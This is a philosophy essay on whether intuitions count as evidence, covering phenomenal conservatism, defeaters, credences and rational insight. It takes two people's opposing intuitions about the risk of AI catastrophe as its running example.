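# Intuitions as Evidence for Risk Judgments: Phenomenal Conservatism and Its Critics

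## What it means for a risk to seem likely

In philosophy, an intuition is the experience of a claim seeming true when one thinks about it, without having derived it from anything else. Philosophers rely on intuitions in ethics, logic and the theory of knowledge, but disagree about whether they are evidence. The disagreement also bears on judgments of risk, especially the risk of AI catastrophe, in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe. Opinions about it therefore rest partly on how likely it seems to the people who hold them, and surveys record those impressions as numbers.

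Consider two people, Ana and Ben, who have read the same books, papers and news reports about AI and understood them equally well. AI catastrophe this century seems likely to Ana and very unlikely to Ben. Ana points out that companies are building systems they do not fully understand, and Ben points out that people have often predicted the end of the world. Each already knows the other's reasons and gives them some weight, and each admits that the reasons do not account for the strength of the feeling. If they set aside all their reasons, catastrophe would still seem likely to Ana and far-fetched to Ben.

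### Seemings, beliefs, hunches and emotions

Ana and Ben each have a seeming, or appearance, which is a conscious state in which something strikes a person as true, whether or not they believe it. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, distinguishes several kinds. It can seem to him that there is a squirrel outside the window (perception), that he ate a tomatillo cake at his last meal (memory), that he is slightly thirsty (introspection), or that nothing can be completely blue and red at once (intellect). An intuition is a seeming that comes from thinking about a claim, and not from perceiving, remembering or consciously inferring. Ana has not seen a catastrophe, does not remember one, and is not drawing a conclusion from premises when one strikes her as likely, so her seeming is an intuition, as is Ben's.

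Philosophers usually show that a seeming is not a belief by pointing to an illusion that persists after it is discovered. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even to someone who has measured both and firmly believes they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) draws a parallel with paradoxes, where someone who knows which proposition is false often still finds it intuitive. Ben would be in a similar position if an argument convinced him that catastrophe is fairly likely, and he changed his career because of it, yet the idea still struck him as far-fetched whenever he thought about it. A person can also have a belief without a seeming, as when someone accepts an expert's estimate and has no feeling about it either way.

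A seeming is harder to separate from an inclination to believe, since the two usually occur together, but Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, describes a case of each without the other. A scientist reads decisive evidence against his own theory and is still inclined to believe it because he badly wants it to be right, though it no longer seems true to him. A professor is convinced that everything is physical, which on her version of the view rules out "zombies", beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Zombies still seem possible to her, but she trusts her theory so much more than her intuitions that she no longer has any conscious inclination to believe they are possible. The scientist's case matters for Ana and Ben because someone who is inclined to believe "it will be fine" only because he wants it to be does not have Ben's intuition, even if he uses Ben's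 words.

A hunch is a guess that a person is willing to act on even though it does not seem true to them. Ana may have a hunch that the first serious AI accident will involve a power grid and drop it as soon as someone questions it, but she gives up her sense that catastrophe is likely less easily.

Emotions often accompany seemings, and people confuse the two in conversation. But someone may dread a catastrophe they think has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and an actuary may find a catastrophe likely while feeling little about it. In *Seemings and Justification*, Tucker makes the same distinction for morality. An act of torture may seem wrong to someone and also revolt them. A philosopher who thinks that seemings justify beliefs can hold that the revulsion helps cause the seeming, but that only the seeming justifies the belief. A gut conviction is a confident belief that rests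 mainly on a seeming, such as Ana's belief that catastrophe is likely or Ben's that it is unlikely.

Some philosophers doubt that seemings exist as a state distinct from these others. Timothy Williamson reports that when he considers a standard philosophical example, he finds only a conscious inclination to believe. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Not So Phenomenal!*, suspect that "it seems that" is a hedge that gives a claim some credit from a certain point of view without ascribing outright belief. If they are right, then when Ana says that catastrophe seems likely, she is giving a cautious verdict, not describing an experience that could support one. Defenders of seemings have no definition to offer in reply. Tucker, who is one of them, concedes that they rely on examples and on metaphors, such as that a seeming "recommends" its content. Their best example is probably Bengson's professor,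 but it persuades only those who find her state of mind coherent. Even if Ana has only an inclination, we can still ask whether it gives her any reason to believe. A favourable answer would be harder to defend, because, as Tucker remarks, it is not easy to see why merely being inclined to believe something should justify believing it.

Many philosophers reserve the word "intuition" for certain claims, such as that no square has five sides or that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong. George Bealer requires that the claim seem necessary, as something that could not have been otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly sets aside a parent's "intuition" that their child is innocent of a crime, and an experienced nurse's immediate sense that an infant has sepsis. By that standard, Ana and Ben have no intuitions about AI catastrophe, because it could either happen or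 not happen. The wider sense of the word, which includes the parent's and the nurse's judgments, is the one that matters for risk. But a philosophical defence of intuition in the narrow sense does not automatically extend to forecasts.

### Justification, defeaters and credence

Asking whether a seeming is evidence means asking whether it justifies a belief, and most justification is provisional. Prima facie justification stands unless something defeats it. A sailor who hears a storm forecast on the radio has prima facie justification for expecting a storm.

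A defeater is a consideration that removes justification, and the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, as when the sailor sees a new satellite image with no storm on it. An undercutting defeater shows that the source is untrustworthy in this instance, as when she learns that the station was replaying last week's forecast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a visitor to a factory who sees widgets that look red, and then hears from the superintendent that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor has lost his reason for thinking so.

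Both kinds can arise for Ana and for Ben. A proof that some method keeps AI systems of any capability under human control would rebut Ana's intuition. If she noticed that catastrophe seemed likely to her only after she had slept badly, that would undercut it. Ben's would be undercut if he found that every unfamiliar danger seems unlikely to him, including those that later happened. Undercutting one intuition doesn't support the other, so if Ana discovers that hers is worthless, she has no more reason than before to think catastrophe improbable.

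Michael Bergmann adds the no-reason defeater, which applies when a person sees that they have no reason for a belief and that the belief is of a sort that needs one. The encyclopedia's example is Johnny, who believes that he will turn into a zombie as soon as he dies and on reflection can find no reason for believing it. A critic could say that Ana and Ben are in Johnny's position. Ana and Ben could answer that how things seem to them is a reason, though phenomenal conservatives and their critics disagree about whether it counts as one.

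Belief also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* centres on credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. The sailor's credence in a storm might be 0.7 after the forecast and 0.1 after the satellite image. Ana's credence in AI catastrophe this century might be 0.6, and Ben's 0.02. Credences, like beliefs, are distinct from seemings. Ana could distrust her intuition and lower her credence to 0.1 while catastrophe still seemed likely to her.

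### What exactly seems true

People who report a strong feeling about AI catastrophe may mean that it will happen, that it is likely, or that some premise in an argument for it is true.

The difference between "it will happen" and "it is likely" is easy to miss, because a confident person may say either. If the century ends without a catastrophe, anyone to whom it seemed that one would happen was mistaken, but someone to whom it seemed likely may have judged the evidence of the time correctly. In the same way, a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain may have judged the evidence correctly even if the day stays dry.

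Work on perception suggests that things can seem probable to people, and that probabilities are not only calculated afterwards. Morrison (2023) argues that distant trail markers sometimes look *probably* blue, rather than simply blue or some other colour. Laasik, who defends the same view, describes an approaching figure who looks as if he could be Isaac, then as if he is probably Isaac, then as if he is almost certainly Isaac. These cases involve vision and apply to thought only by analogy, though McGinn's *A Philosophy of Seeming* does list "probabilistic seemings" as a kind, alongside moral and mathematical ones. If the analogy holds, Ana's intuition has a probability in its content, which is distinct from the strength of the intuition. Those who believe in seemings generally hold that some are stronger than others. A person can have a faint impression that catastrophe is nearly certain,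 or a vivid and stubborn one that its chance is about one in ten.

Theorists of credence also disagree about whether the degree belongs to the attitude or to its content. On the traditional view, to have a high credence in rain is to take a strong attitude to the claim that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue instead that it is to believe that rain is probable, where "probable" refers to how well the evidence supports the claim. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether a second coin will have two heads or two tails. For a person who does not know which kind of coin was chosen, the probability that the second coin will land heads is ½, even though the result is already settled. Buchanan and Dogramaci also assume that one body of evidence never gives a claim two different probabilities. On their account, then, if Ana and Ben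 really do share all their evidence, they contradict each other and at least one of them is wrong. On the traditional view, they take attitudes of different strength to the same claim, and showing that one of them has made a mistake requires a further argument.

People can also have intuitions about the premises of an argument for risk. It may seem obvious to Ana that people could not control a system far more capable than themselves, and to Ben that people would notice the danger in time and stop. General claims like these are closer to what philosophers usually mean by intuitions, but they do not determine the probability of catastrophe. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio give the example of an object that looks red and round. If each property has a probability of 0.6 given how the object looks, and the two are independent, the probability that it has both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Similarly, Ana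 could be right to think that each of an argument's two independent premises is more likely true than not, but if each has a probability of 0.6, the argument supports a probability of only 0.36 for its conclusion. Any higher probability would have to come from the chance that catastrophe happens in some other way.

### Bare intuitions and forgotten arguments

An intuition about risk may also be bare, arising when the person considers the claim, with no argument behind it now or earlier, or it may sum up arguments that the person once followed and has since forgotten. Ana has read about AI for years. She may have worked through thirty arguments, found twenty of them good, and now remember only the impression they left.

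Such forgetting is ordinary. *Forget and Forgive* (2015) observes that most beliefs outlive the memory of their original bases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes a distracted party guest who hears that someone is from Santa Fe, immediately forgets being told, and is slightly puzzled to find himself believing it. His belief was justified when he formed it, but philosophers disagree about what justifies it a moment later. Similarly, Bengson finds it intuitive that there is no largest prime number, though he learned this from Euclid's proof.

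Ana may not be able to tell by introspection whether her feeling that catastrophe is likely condenses arguments she has forgotten or is a bare intuition. Both fit the definition of an intuition, because in neither case is she consciously inferring anything. If the feeling condenses arguments, someone could in principle recover them from her old notes and test them, and the feeling would deserve about as much trust as they do. A bare intuition has no arguments to recover. But condensed feelings can mislead, because people forget defeaters as well as reasons. Ana may once have read a good reply to the argument that impressed her most, then forgotten the reply while the impression stayed. Ben may have dismissed the whole subject years ago because of a limit on AI systems that no longer holds, and forgotten that this was his reason.

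Phenomenal conservatives hold that every seeming justifies belief to some degree in the absence of defeaters, and other philosophers deny this. In the case of Ana and Ben, the dispute is over whether the fact that catastrophe seems likely to Ana gives her a reason to believe that it is likely, and whether the opposite seeming gives Ben a reason to believe the opposite. It is not about whether taking precautions would be prudent, since even a small probability might warrant them. A further question is whether a third person, who has read what Ana and Ben have read and has no feeling either way, would learn anything about the risk from hearing how it seems to each of them, or would learn only about Ana and Ben.

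## Phenomenal conservatism: how things seem is a reason to believe

Michael Huemer named phenomenal conservatism in his 2001 book *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, and most later discussion concerns his version. On this view, Ana and Ben each have some reason for their opposite beliefs simply because of how things seem to them.

### The wording of the principle

The 2001 version of phenomenal conservatism, which Smithies quotes in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, is that if it seems to someone "as if p", then that person "thereby has at least prima facie justification for believing that p". Huemer's (2007) revised version, in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, is that if it seems to someone that p, then, "in the absence of defeaters", that person "thereby has at least some degree of justification for believing that p". The revision extended the principle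 from the justification of beliefs that a person does not infer from other beliefs to justification in general.

The word "thereby" means that the seeming itself provides the justification. Reviewing the essays that Tucker collected on the subject, Elijah Chudnoff points out that someone could accept the principle without this word and still deny that seemings justify anything. Earl Conee takes roughly that position. He thinks that things often seem true to people because they have evidence for them, and that the evidence is what justifies belief. Conee could allow that Ana has some justification if her feeling reflects good evidence she still has, but not if it is a bare intuition. Huemer's principle gives her some justification in both cases.

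The word also means that Ana does not have to reason that catastrophe seems likely to her, that what seems likely to her usually is, and that catastrophe is therefore likely. As Moretti (2017) explains in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, her justification does not depend on any belief about whether her faculties are working, or even on the belief that she has the seeming.

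Huemer added "at least some degree" after the critic Michael Tooley persuaded him to revise the original wording, since a weak and wavering appearance should not fully justify a belief. Moretti thinks Huemer still makes a stronger assumption, that clear and firm seemings justify outright belief when nothing defeats them. Moretti also thinks most of the debate is about this assumption.

The phrase "in the absence of defeaters" means that people can trust how things seem to them unless they have grounds for doubt. Some critics demand positive evidence that a person's seemings are reliable before those seemings can justify anything. Huemer does not, so Ana and Ben don't have to establish their reliability as forecasters. But good evidence that people's impressions of unprecedented risks are unreliable would count against both of them.

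Smithies distinguishes three versions of the view. The weak version is that a seeming is enough to give a person some defeasible justification. The strong version adds that people have justification only because of seemings. The global version is that a person has enough justification to believe something exactly when, and because, it seems true strongly enough on balance. Ana and Ben need only the weak version, which Smithies accepts. But he thinks that only perceptual experiences and perceptual memories present their contents as true in the way the principle requires. If he is right, neither Ana nor Ben has a seeming of that kind.

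### Pryor's dogmatism about perception

James Pryor had already defended a narrower view, which he calls dogmatism, in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor, 2000). He argues that having a perceptual experience of something's being so gives a person immediate prima facie justification for believing it. The justification is immediate because it does not rest on justification for believing anything else. A person who seems to see a hand has reason to believe that there is a hand, even if they can offer no independent argument that their eyes are not deceiving them.

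Pryor thinks that experience alone justifies only "perceptually basic" beliefs, such as that there is a light ahead, and not everything that people take themselves to see. For example, a driver glances at the fuel gauge, sees that it reads "E", and believes at once that the tank is empty. She has not consciously reasoned, but her justification depends on what she knows about cars and gauges. Similarly, someone who seems to see a policeman is relying on the sight of a figure in a blue coat and on knowledge of how people dress.

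The fuel gauge is a useful comparison for intuitions about risk, though Pryor's paper is about perception. Ana's impression that catastrophe is likely may come to her as quickly as the driver's belief, but its justification may still depend on what she knows about AI. To apply Pryor's restriction to thought, one would have to say which claims about AI are basic, and "catastrophe is likely" looks more like "the tank is empty" than like "there is a light ahead". Huemer accepts no such restriction. It seems to him an unmotivated double standard to say that an experience can justify believing that a nugget is shiny and yellow, but not that it is gold.

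### Why seemings must differ from beliefs

If a seeming were only a belief, phenomenal conservatism would imply that beliefs support themselves. Richard Foley devised a thought experiment to show the problem with this. Suppose Ben's evidence falls just short of justifying the belief that catastrophe is unlikely, but he believes it anyway. If believing something were a reason to believe it, his belief would become justified as soon as he formed it. Huemer argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it would not be odd for a seeming to make up the same shortfall, because the seeming is distinct from the belief.

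A claim can still seem true to people who no longer believe it, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. Huemer's example is the principle that for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Mathematicians know that this principle leads to contradictions.

He has another reason for separating seemings from inclinations to believe. He is inclined to believe that there is a white cat on the couch because that is how things look to him, and this would explain nothing if the look were just the inclination.

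### Strength

According to Smithies, Huemer holds that a seeming justifies belief in proportion to its strength. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition*, Huemer (2006) says it plausibly matters how clear and firm an appearance is, how well it fits with the person's other appearances, and whether it also seems reliable to the person. By this standard, an impression that Ana has had steadily for years and that fits with most of what she thinks about technology counts for more than a passing one.

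A strong seeming supports its own content. A firm impression that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten would give Ana strong support for that figure, not for the claim that catastrophe will happen. The principle also gives no way to convert firmness into a number, so two people could agree that Ana's intuition is firm and disagree entirely about how far it should move her credence.

The strength of an intuition is also judged from the inside. Laurence BonJour, a critic of Huemer, adds a further condition, that an intuition justifies a belief only if it follows reasonably careful thought. Huemer replies that even a cursory glance at a claim can give some justification. He says hasty impressions usually deserve little trust because we know that haste leads to error, and this knowledge defeats the justification they give. If we discovered that we made more mistakes the longer we thought,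 we would want to require haste. So if Ben dismissed AI catastrophe after thirty seconds' thought, Huemer can still criticise him, but only because Ben has reason to know that thirty seconds is too short.

### The argument from the subject's own point of view

Tucker quotes Matthew McGrath's version of one argument for the principle. Suppose that something seems true to you, and you have no good evidence against it and no good evidence that the seeming is unreliable. It would be unreasonable to disbelieve it, and also unreasonable to suspend judgment, since it seems true and nothing counts against it. The only reasonable attitude left is belief.

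Huemer's 2006 paper supports the same conclusion with the case of Susan, a brain in a vat whose sensory experiences are all illusory but who has a reliable power of clairvoyance. She seems to see a dog that isn't there, and she has a clairvoyant experience of a purple unicorn that really exists. The two experiences seem equally clear and reliable to her. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable method, have to say that she should believe in the unicorn but not the dog. If she did, she could truthfully say that the two experiences seem alike in every way that matters, and that she accepts only one of them for no apparent reason. Huemer calls this the Absurd Speech, because no rational person could be in the state of mind it describes. He concludes that justification depends on how things seem to the person.

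Tucker accepts phenomenal conservatism, but he does not think that these cases establish it. They may show only that a seeming *commits* a person to a belief, in the sense that any other attitude would be incoherent. He compares this to a man whose ultimate aim is to eat every rock he finds. Walking past a rock would be incoherent for him, but the aim is too stupid to make eating the rock reasonable, so every option is irrational. If a seeming can leave someone in a similar position, for example because it came from an irrational belief they have forgotten, they might be irrational to reject what seems true and still unjustified in accepting it.

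McGrath's argument is also limited when applied to risk because it considers only three options: belief, disbelief and suspended judgment. Ana can raise her credence in catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.25 without taking any of them. The argument also assumes that nothing counts against the seeming, but Ana knows Ben's reasons, which may count against it.

### The self-defeat argument

Huemer's best-known argument is that nobody can justifiably reject the principle. It runs as follows.

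1. Apart from cases such as wishful thinking and leaps of faith, people's beliefs rest on how things seem to them.
2. A belief is justified only if it rests on something that is a source of justification.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that seemings are not a source of justification.

Huemer supports the claim that beliefs rest on seemings with the example of a person who believes there is a cat in the room. The cat causes the belief only by causing it to appear that there is a cat. If the cat were not there but the appearance stayed the same, the person would believe the same thing. The requirement about sources reflects the difference between having justification for a belief and holding it for that reason. For example, if a man understands the evidence for evolution but accepts evolution only because his tarot reader tells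 him to, his belief is poorly based even though he has good reasons for it.

Conee objects that people often infer conclusions that do not themselves seem true. Huemer can answer that the premises they started from seemed true. For example, a detective may infer that a suspect is guilty without having any impression of guilt, but the inference starts from a hair that someone saw at the crime scene.

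The main reply, from BonJour, is that the argument proves too little. The blog post *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010) presents its conclusion as the claim that there are justified beliefs only if appearances are *sometimes* a source of justification. Some appearances may still justify nothing. A critic could consistently trust appearances in logic and perception and distrust them elsewhere, provided that the case for distrust rests on the trusted kind.

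Huemer's first answer is that if an appearance justifies a belief only when some further condition holds, such as that the claim seems necessary, then the believer must hold the belief partly because of that condition. People generally do not. They believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and someone with no concept of necessity would believe it too. His second answer is that the restriction must not be arbitrary. A theory on which no appearance justifies any belief, except the appearance that the theory itself is true, would avoid self-defeat but would give nobody a reason to accept it.

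Peter Markie's response to the answer about necessity seems right, because a condition can be required for a justification to work without being part of what the belief rests on. For example, a signature may bind only an adult, but the signature makes the agreement, and the signer need not have thought about her age. The demand for a non-arbitrary restriction is fair, but critics may be able to meet it. They could exclude intuitions about unprecedented events on the grounds that people have had no chance to correct their errors about them, and they could defend this rule by observation and ordinary reasoning.

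The reply therefore shows that the argument does not prove that *every* seeming justifies belief, though the argument retains some force against anyone who says that no seeming ever does. Tucker reports that the argument has been widely criticized, and that he and William Lycan, another supporter of phenomenal conservatism, distance themselves from it. Mizrahi (2014), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments*, adds that defenders of rival theories can construct parallel arguments, though Huemer denies that these are sound. A reliabilist, for instance, might say that all our justified beliefs rest on reliable methods, so anyone who justifiably denied reliabilism would be relying on what they denied. A critic can distrust both Ana's and Ben's intuitions because of evidence about forecasting without defeating his own position.

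### Simplicity and scepticism

Huemer also argues for the principle on the grounds that it explains so much with a single rule, covering perception, memory, mathematics, morality and knowledge of one's own mind. Smithies regards this simplicity as a defect because he thinks the principle treats logic, inference and introspection as if they worked like eyesight, when rationality in those areas has a structure that perception lacks.

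Memory is a difficult case for the rule because people hold most of their beliefs without having them in mind, and those beliefs don't seem true to them at the time. Huemer answers in *Evidence Is Seemings* that a person needs evidence to acquire a belief but not to keep it. Keeping it requires only that memory work normally and that no defeater turn up. If Ana based her belief on good arguments she has since forgotten, she may still be justified on this account, whether or not catastrophe now seems likely to her.

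The appeal to scepticism concerns doubts that nobody can rule out in advance, such as whether you are dreaming or deceived by a demon. Phenomenal conservatives and Pryor both hold that if there seems to be a table in front of you, you can justifiably believe it is there until some evidence of deception appears. They reject the sceptic's demand that you first have independent reason to dismiss such doubts. Huemer uses the same reasoning against those who want proof that appearances are reliable. If every source of justification needed a further justification for trusting it, that one would need another, and so on without end.

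Moretti argues that this protection disappears when people reflect. Suppose a person notices that a claim merely *seems* true to them, and thinks of explanations for the seeming on which the claim would be false. If they have no grounds for thinking those explanations false or improbable, the seeming no longer justifies believing the claim. If they do have such grounds, their justification comes from an inference about what best explains the seeming. McCain and Moretti describe this in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism* as a seeming losing its inherent power to justify.

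Pryor's account suggests an answer for the table. The only defeaters he counts are ordinary evidence, the kind a scientist or a person in the street would use, and the bare possibility of a demon is not evidence of that kind. But the other explanations Ana can think of for her intuition are ordinary. She may have spent years among people who expect catastrophe, or she may find most new technologies alarming. Once she has wondered where her intuition came from, she needs some reason to think the danger itself explains it better than her company or temperament does.

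McCain builds a rival theory on this thought, in which an appearance justifies a belief because the belief's truth best explains the appearance. McAllister (2026), in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification*, points out that such an explanation would justify a person's actual belief only if the person based the belief on it in the right way. Ana would meet this condition only if the explanation were part of why she believes.

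### When the arguments seem to add up

Unlike Ana, many people who worry about AI would point to particular arguments that, taken together, seem to them to make catastrophe likely. Huemer calls this an inferential seeming, in which a conclusion appears true or probable in light of certain premises. It differs from an intuition, which does not come from conscious inference.

Moretti sets out the conditions under which such a seeming justifies a belief on Huemer's theory. The person must already have some justification for the premises, and that justification must not depend on the conclusion. The conclusion must seem true or probable given the premises. The person must have no defeater strong enough to remove the justification completely. Belief in the premises must also cause belief in the conclusion through the seeming, and not by some accidental route.

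An inference can depend on background knowledge that a person does not consciously consider. Someone comes home to find the couch shredded, knows that the cat has been in all day, and concludes that the cat did it. This inference depends on knowing that cats have sharp claws and that fabric does not shred on its own, but the person does not stop to think about either. A person who moves from "companies are building systems they do not understand" to "catastrophe is likely" relies on a much larger and less certain background, including assumptions about how those systems will behave and how governments will respond.

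Under phenomenal conservatism, an inference can justify a belief even if its premises do not support its conclusion. Huemer gives the example of a skilled mathematician whose careful proof contains a subtle mistake she has not detected. He thinks her belief in the conclusion is justified, because she has no reason to doubt the proof and it would be irrational for her to reject its conclusion. Tooley and others find this unacceptable because they hold that a fallacious inference cannot justify anything. Even some philosophers sympathetic to the theory prefer to restrict its principle to beliefs that people do not infer.

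But the mathematician has checked her proof, and few people have checked an argument for or against AI catastrophe as carefully. An argument for catastrophe may seem to make it likely because each premise seems likely, even though the premises are unlikely to all be true. If Huemer is right, a person who hasn't noticed this has some justification for believing that catastrophe is likely until someone points it out. Inferential seemings have an advantage over bare intuitions because they come with premises that other people can examine.

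They also create a risk of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Ana accepts an argument for catastrophe, and this makes catastrophe begin to seem likely to her on its own. She may think she now has both an argument and an intuition. Tucker compares this with testimony. If Bill tells you there is free pizza on the quad and then Jill tells you the same, your confidence should rise, unless you learn that Jill heard it from Bill. Similarly, Ana's intuition can add to her justification only while she reasonably thinks it is independent of the argument. Anyone who has read about AI for years and then finds that catastrophe "just seems likely" has good reason to suspect that this intuition is not independent of the arguments they have read.

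### When seemings conflict

On Huemer's theory, the defeaters of seemings also come from seemings. A stick half under water looks bent, but if you put your hand in and it feels straight, that counts against the visual appearance. According to Smithies, when seemings conflict, the justification that remains depends only on their relative strengths.

*The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* (2026) argues that this is a problem for the view that an appearance is both necessary and sufficient for a justified belief when there are no defeaters. If the feel of the stick defeats the look, then the look should also defeat the feel, and neither would justify anything. But people plainly do have a justified belief about the stick, so something must favor one appearance over the other. The paper considers and rejects the strength, number and quality of the appearances, higher-order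 appearances (such as the appearance that touch is the better guide), and unjustified beliefs. It concludes that only justified beliefs that do not ultimately rest on appearances can do this. The strong view allows no such beliefs, so the paper recommends a weaker version. Kelp, in *Internalism, phenomenal conservatism, and defeat*, also argues that cases of defeat cause trouble for phenomenal conservatism.

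A phenomenal conservative could reply that illusions rarely leave people unsure what to believe. The stick feels straight, which fits with how it looks before and after it is in the water and with memories of other sticks. Only its bent look in the water conflicts with the rest. Huemer (2006) counts this kind of fit as relevant to justification. The critic will say that fit only adds more appearances to one side, and that it gives us no reason to favor that side unless we already have justified beliefs about which appearances to trust. This disagreement is hard to resolve, but it doesn't affect the weak version, since a seeming could give some justification even if settling conflicts required something else.

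The problem is more pressing for AI catastrophe than for the stick in water. Suppose that catastrophe seems likely to Ana when she reads about what new systems can do, and far-fetched when she walks through her quiet neighbourhood an hour later. Both impressions are clear, and each fits with much else that seems true to her. She could check the stick by taking it out of the water, but she has no such check here. If she has only these impressions, she has no obvious reason to favour either, and she would do better to look for evidence about which kind of impression has tended to be right.

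### What the principle gives Ana and Ben

The principle concerns what each person has reason to believe given how things seem to that person, so Ben's seeming does not conflict with Ana's in the same direct way. Ana can have some justification for believing that catastrophe is likely while Ben has some for believing that it is unlikely. But each knows that the other has read and understood the same material and has the opposite impression, which gives them both some reason to doubt their own.

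The principle also doesn't specify how much justification a seeming provides. Huemer says that acting on a belief may require more justification when the consequences are serious. He makes this point about a critic's example of a man to whom it simply seems that he should kill everyone outside the one true religion. So neither Ana nor Ben could support a policy merely by saying how the future seems to them.

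Ana and Ben may both have defeaters already. Markie imagines someone whose brain malfunction makes it seem to them, when they look at a walnut tree, that it was planted on April 24, 1914. The principle appears to give this person some justification for believing it. Huemer accepts this result for someone with no relevant background knowledge, but replies that any normal person knows people cannot tell when a tree was planted by looking at it, which defeats the seeming. Critics raise similar objections about seemings that come from wishes or fears, and Bayesian critics ask whether any such view fits the rules of probability. For Ana and Ben, the more practical difficulty is that nobody has yet shown that people can tell how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is by how likely it seems. If there is good evidence that they cannot, it defeats both Ana's intuition and Ben's.

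## Rational insight: intuition as understanding of why something must be so

Two circles can cross at no more than two points, and most people who picture the circles can see that this has to be so. They are in a better position than the person in Markie's example, who has an impression of the day a walnut tree was planted but no idea where that impression came from. Laurence BonJour, George Bealer, Elijah Chudnoff and Ernest Sosa all require more of an intuition than Huemer does, though they disagree about what.

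Their model is rational insight, which is seeing that a claim is true, and why, by understanding it. Insight gives *a priori* justification, which does not depend on any experience beyond what a person needed to understand the claim.

### Grasping that something must be so

BonJour's standard example is the claim that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. In a 1998 passage quoted by Morlock, he reports that once he understands this claim, he can "see or grasp or apprehend" that it cannot fail to be true, because of what redness and greenness are. He reaches this insight directly, without working through an argument, but calls it "anything but arbitrary". BonJour accepts that apparent insights can be mistaken, and he thinks insight reaches only necessary truths, those that could not have been false.

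His main argument is that a person who rejects insight altogether has no reason to trust any inference, including those of science. Any conclusion that goes beyond what people have observed depends on a step from the observations to the conclusion, and nobody can observe that the step is a good one.

Critics object that "seeing" and "grasping" are metaphors. We see objects because light travels from them to our eyes, but nothing travels to a thinker from the nature of redness. BonJour answers that a property can itself be part of the content of a thought, so no channel between the two is needed. This still leaves much unexplained about how thinking of a property reveals what must be true of it. A related worry is that a false insight can feel just like a real one. BonJour relies on further reflection to expose such mistakes, which works reasonably well for colours and arithmetic, where a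 person can go over the same simple claim many times and compare it with others.

### What understanding a concept guarantees

Bealer tries to explain the link between intuition and truth by asking what it takes to have a concept. He requires that an intuition seem necessarily true, so in *A Theory of the A Priori* (1999) he sets aside the "physical intuition" that a house will fall if someone undermines it. It does not seem that the house must fall, since it could stay where it is or even rise into the air.

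To show that rational intuitions are evidence, he turns the empiricism of W. V. Quine against itself. Quine's followers hold three principles:

1. A person's evidence consists only of experiences and observations.
2. A theory is justified only if it belongs to the simplest overall account of that evidence.
3. The natural sciences are that account.

But the sciences, in their simplest formulation, do not include terms such as "justified" and "evidence", or definitions of them. The three principles are therefore not part of science, and by their own standard nobody is justified in believing them. Bealer proposes changing the first principle so that intuitions also count as evidence. Like Huemer's self-defeat argument, this argument supports trusting some intuitions but does not establish which ones.

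Bealer then argues that intuitions are evidence because they have a reliable tie to the truth. He imagines a creature whose guesses about extremely hard mathematics are right because superior beings plant them by telepathy. The creature knows nothing about these beings, and its guess that Fermat's Last Theorem is true gives it no reason to believe the theorem. Bealer concludes that the tie must be necessary rather than an accident of nature. In good enough cognitive conditions, a theory built from someone's intuitions would be mostly right about which of those intuitions were true. Actual people come close to such conditions only when they think about fairly elementary claims.

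Understanding is supposed to provide the tie. A man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh has the concept of arthritis only in a weak sense, because he does not realise that arthritis affects joints. To show what full possession involves, Bealer describes a woman who uses a word of her own, "multigon", in her journal. She has applied it to pentagons, octagons and figures with many more sides, but has never considered triangles. She then asks whether a triangle could be a multigon. It will seem to her that it could if her word stands for any closed figure with straight sides, and that it could not if the word stands only for such figures with five or more sides. If her intuition went the wrong way, we would say that she did not fully have the concept or was not thinking clearly. On this view, getting such cases right is part of fully having a concept.

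People cannot easily tell whether they fully possess a concept. Sarch (2010) argues in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy* that even if Bealer is right about concepts, it does not follow that people can answer the central questions of philosophy by reflecting on their intuitions. Bealer's defence is that some possible thinker could fully possess the concepts in question, and that a person's intuitions improve as mistakes and gaps in understanding disappear. But he allows that the laws of nature might prevent an actual person from ever having the intuitions that would settle a question. So his account may be correct about ideal thinkers but give little reassurance to people who have to rely on the intuitions they have now.

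### Seeming to see what makes a claim true

In *The nature of intuitive justification*, Chudnoff (2010) tries to distinguish intuitions that justify beliefs from propositions that simply pop into someone's head by looking at the experience itself. In one of his examples, you look at a friend and it seems to you that she is smiling. You also seem to see the smile, which is what makes this true. It may seem to you as well that she is happy, but the smile is only evidence of happiness. Chudnoff says your experience has "presentational phenomenology" with respect to her smiling, but not with respect to her being happy. He argues that intuitions justify beliefs because they have presentational phenomenology too.

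His main example is Albert, who wonders whether every concave figure can be rounded out into a convex one with a larger area and a shorter perimeter. At first this seems neither true nor false to him. Then he imagines rounding out one such figure, recognises it as an instance of something general, and the claim strikes him as true. In a second case, Albert considers the claim that the bigger of two numbers is the average of their sum and their difference. (For 7 and 3, the sum is 10 and the difference is 4, and the average of 10 and 4 is 7.) He notices that the difference is the amount the smaller number needs to equal the bigger one, so adding it to the sum gives twice the bigger number.

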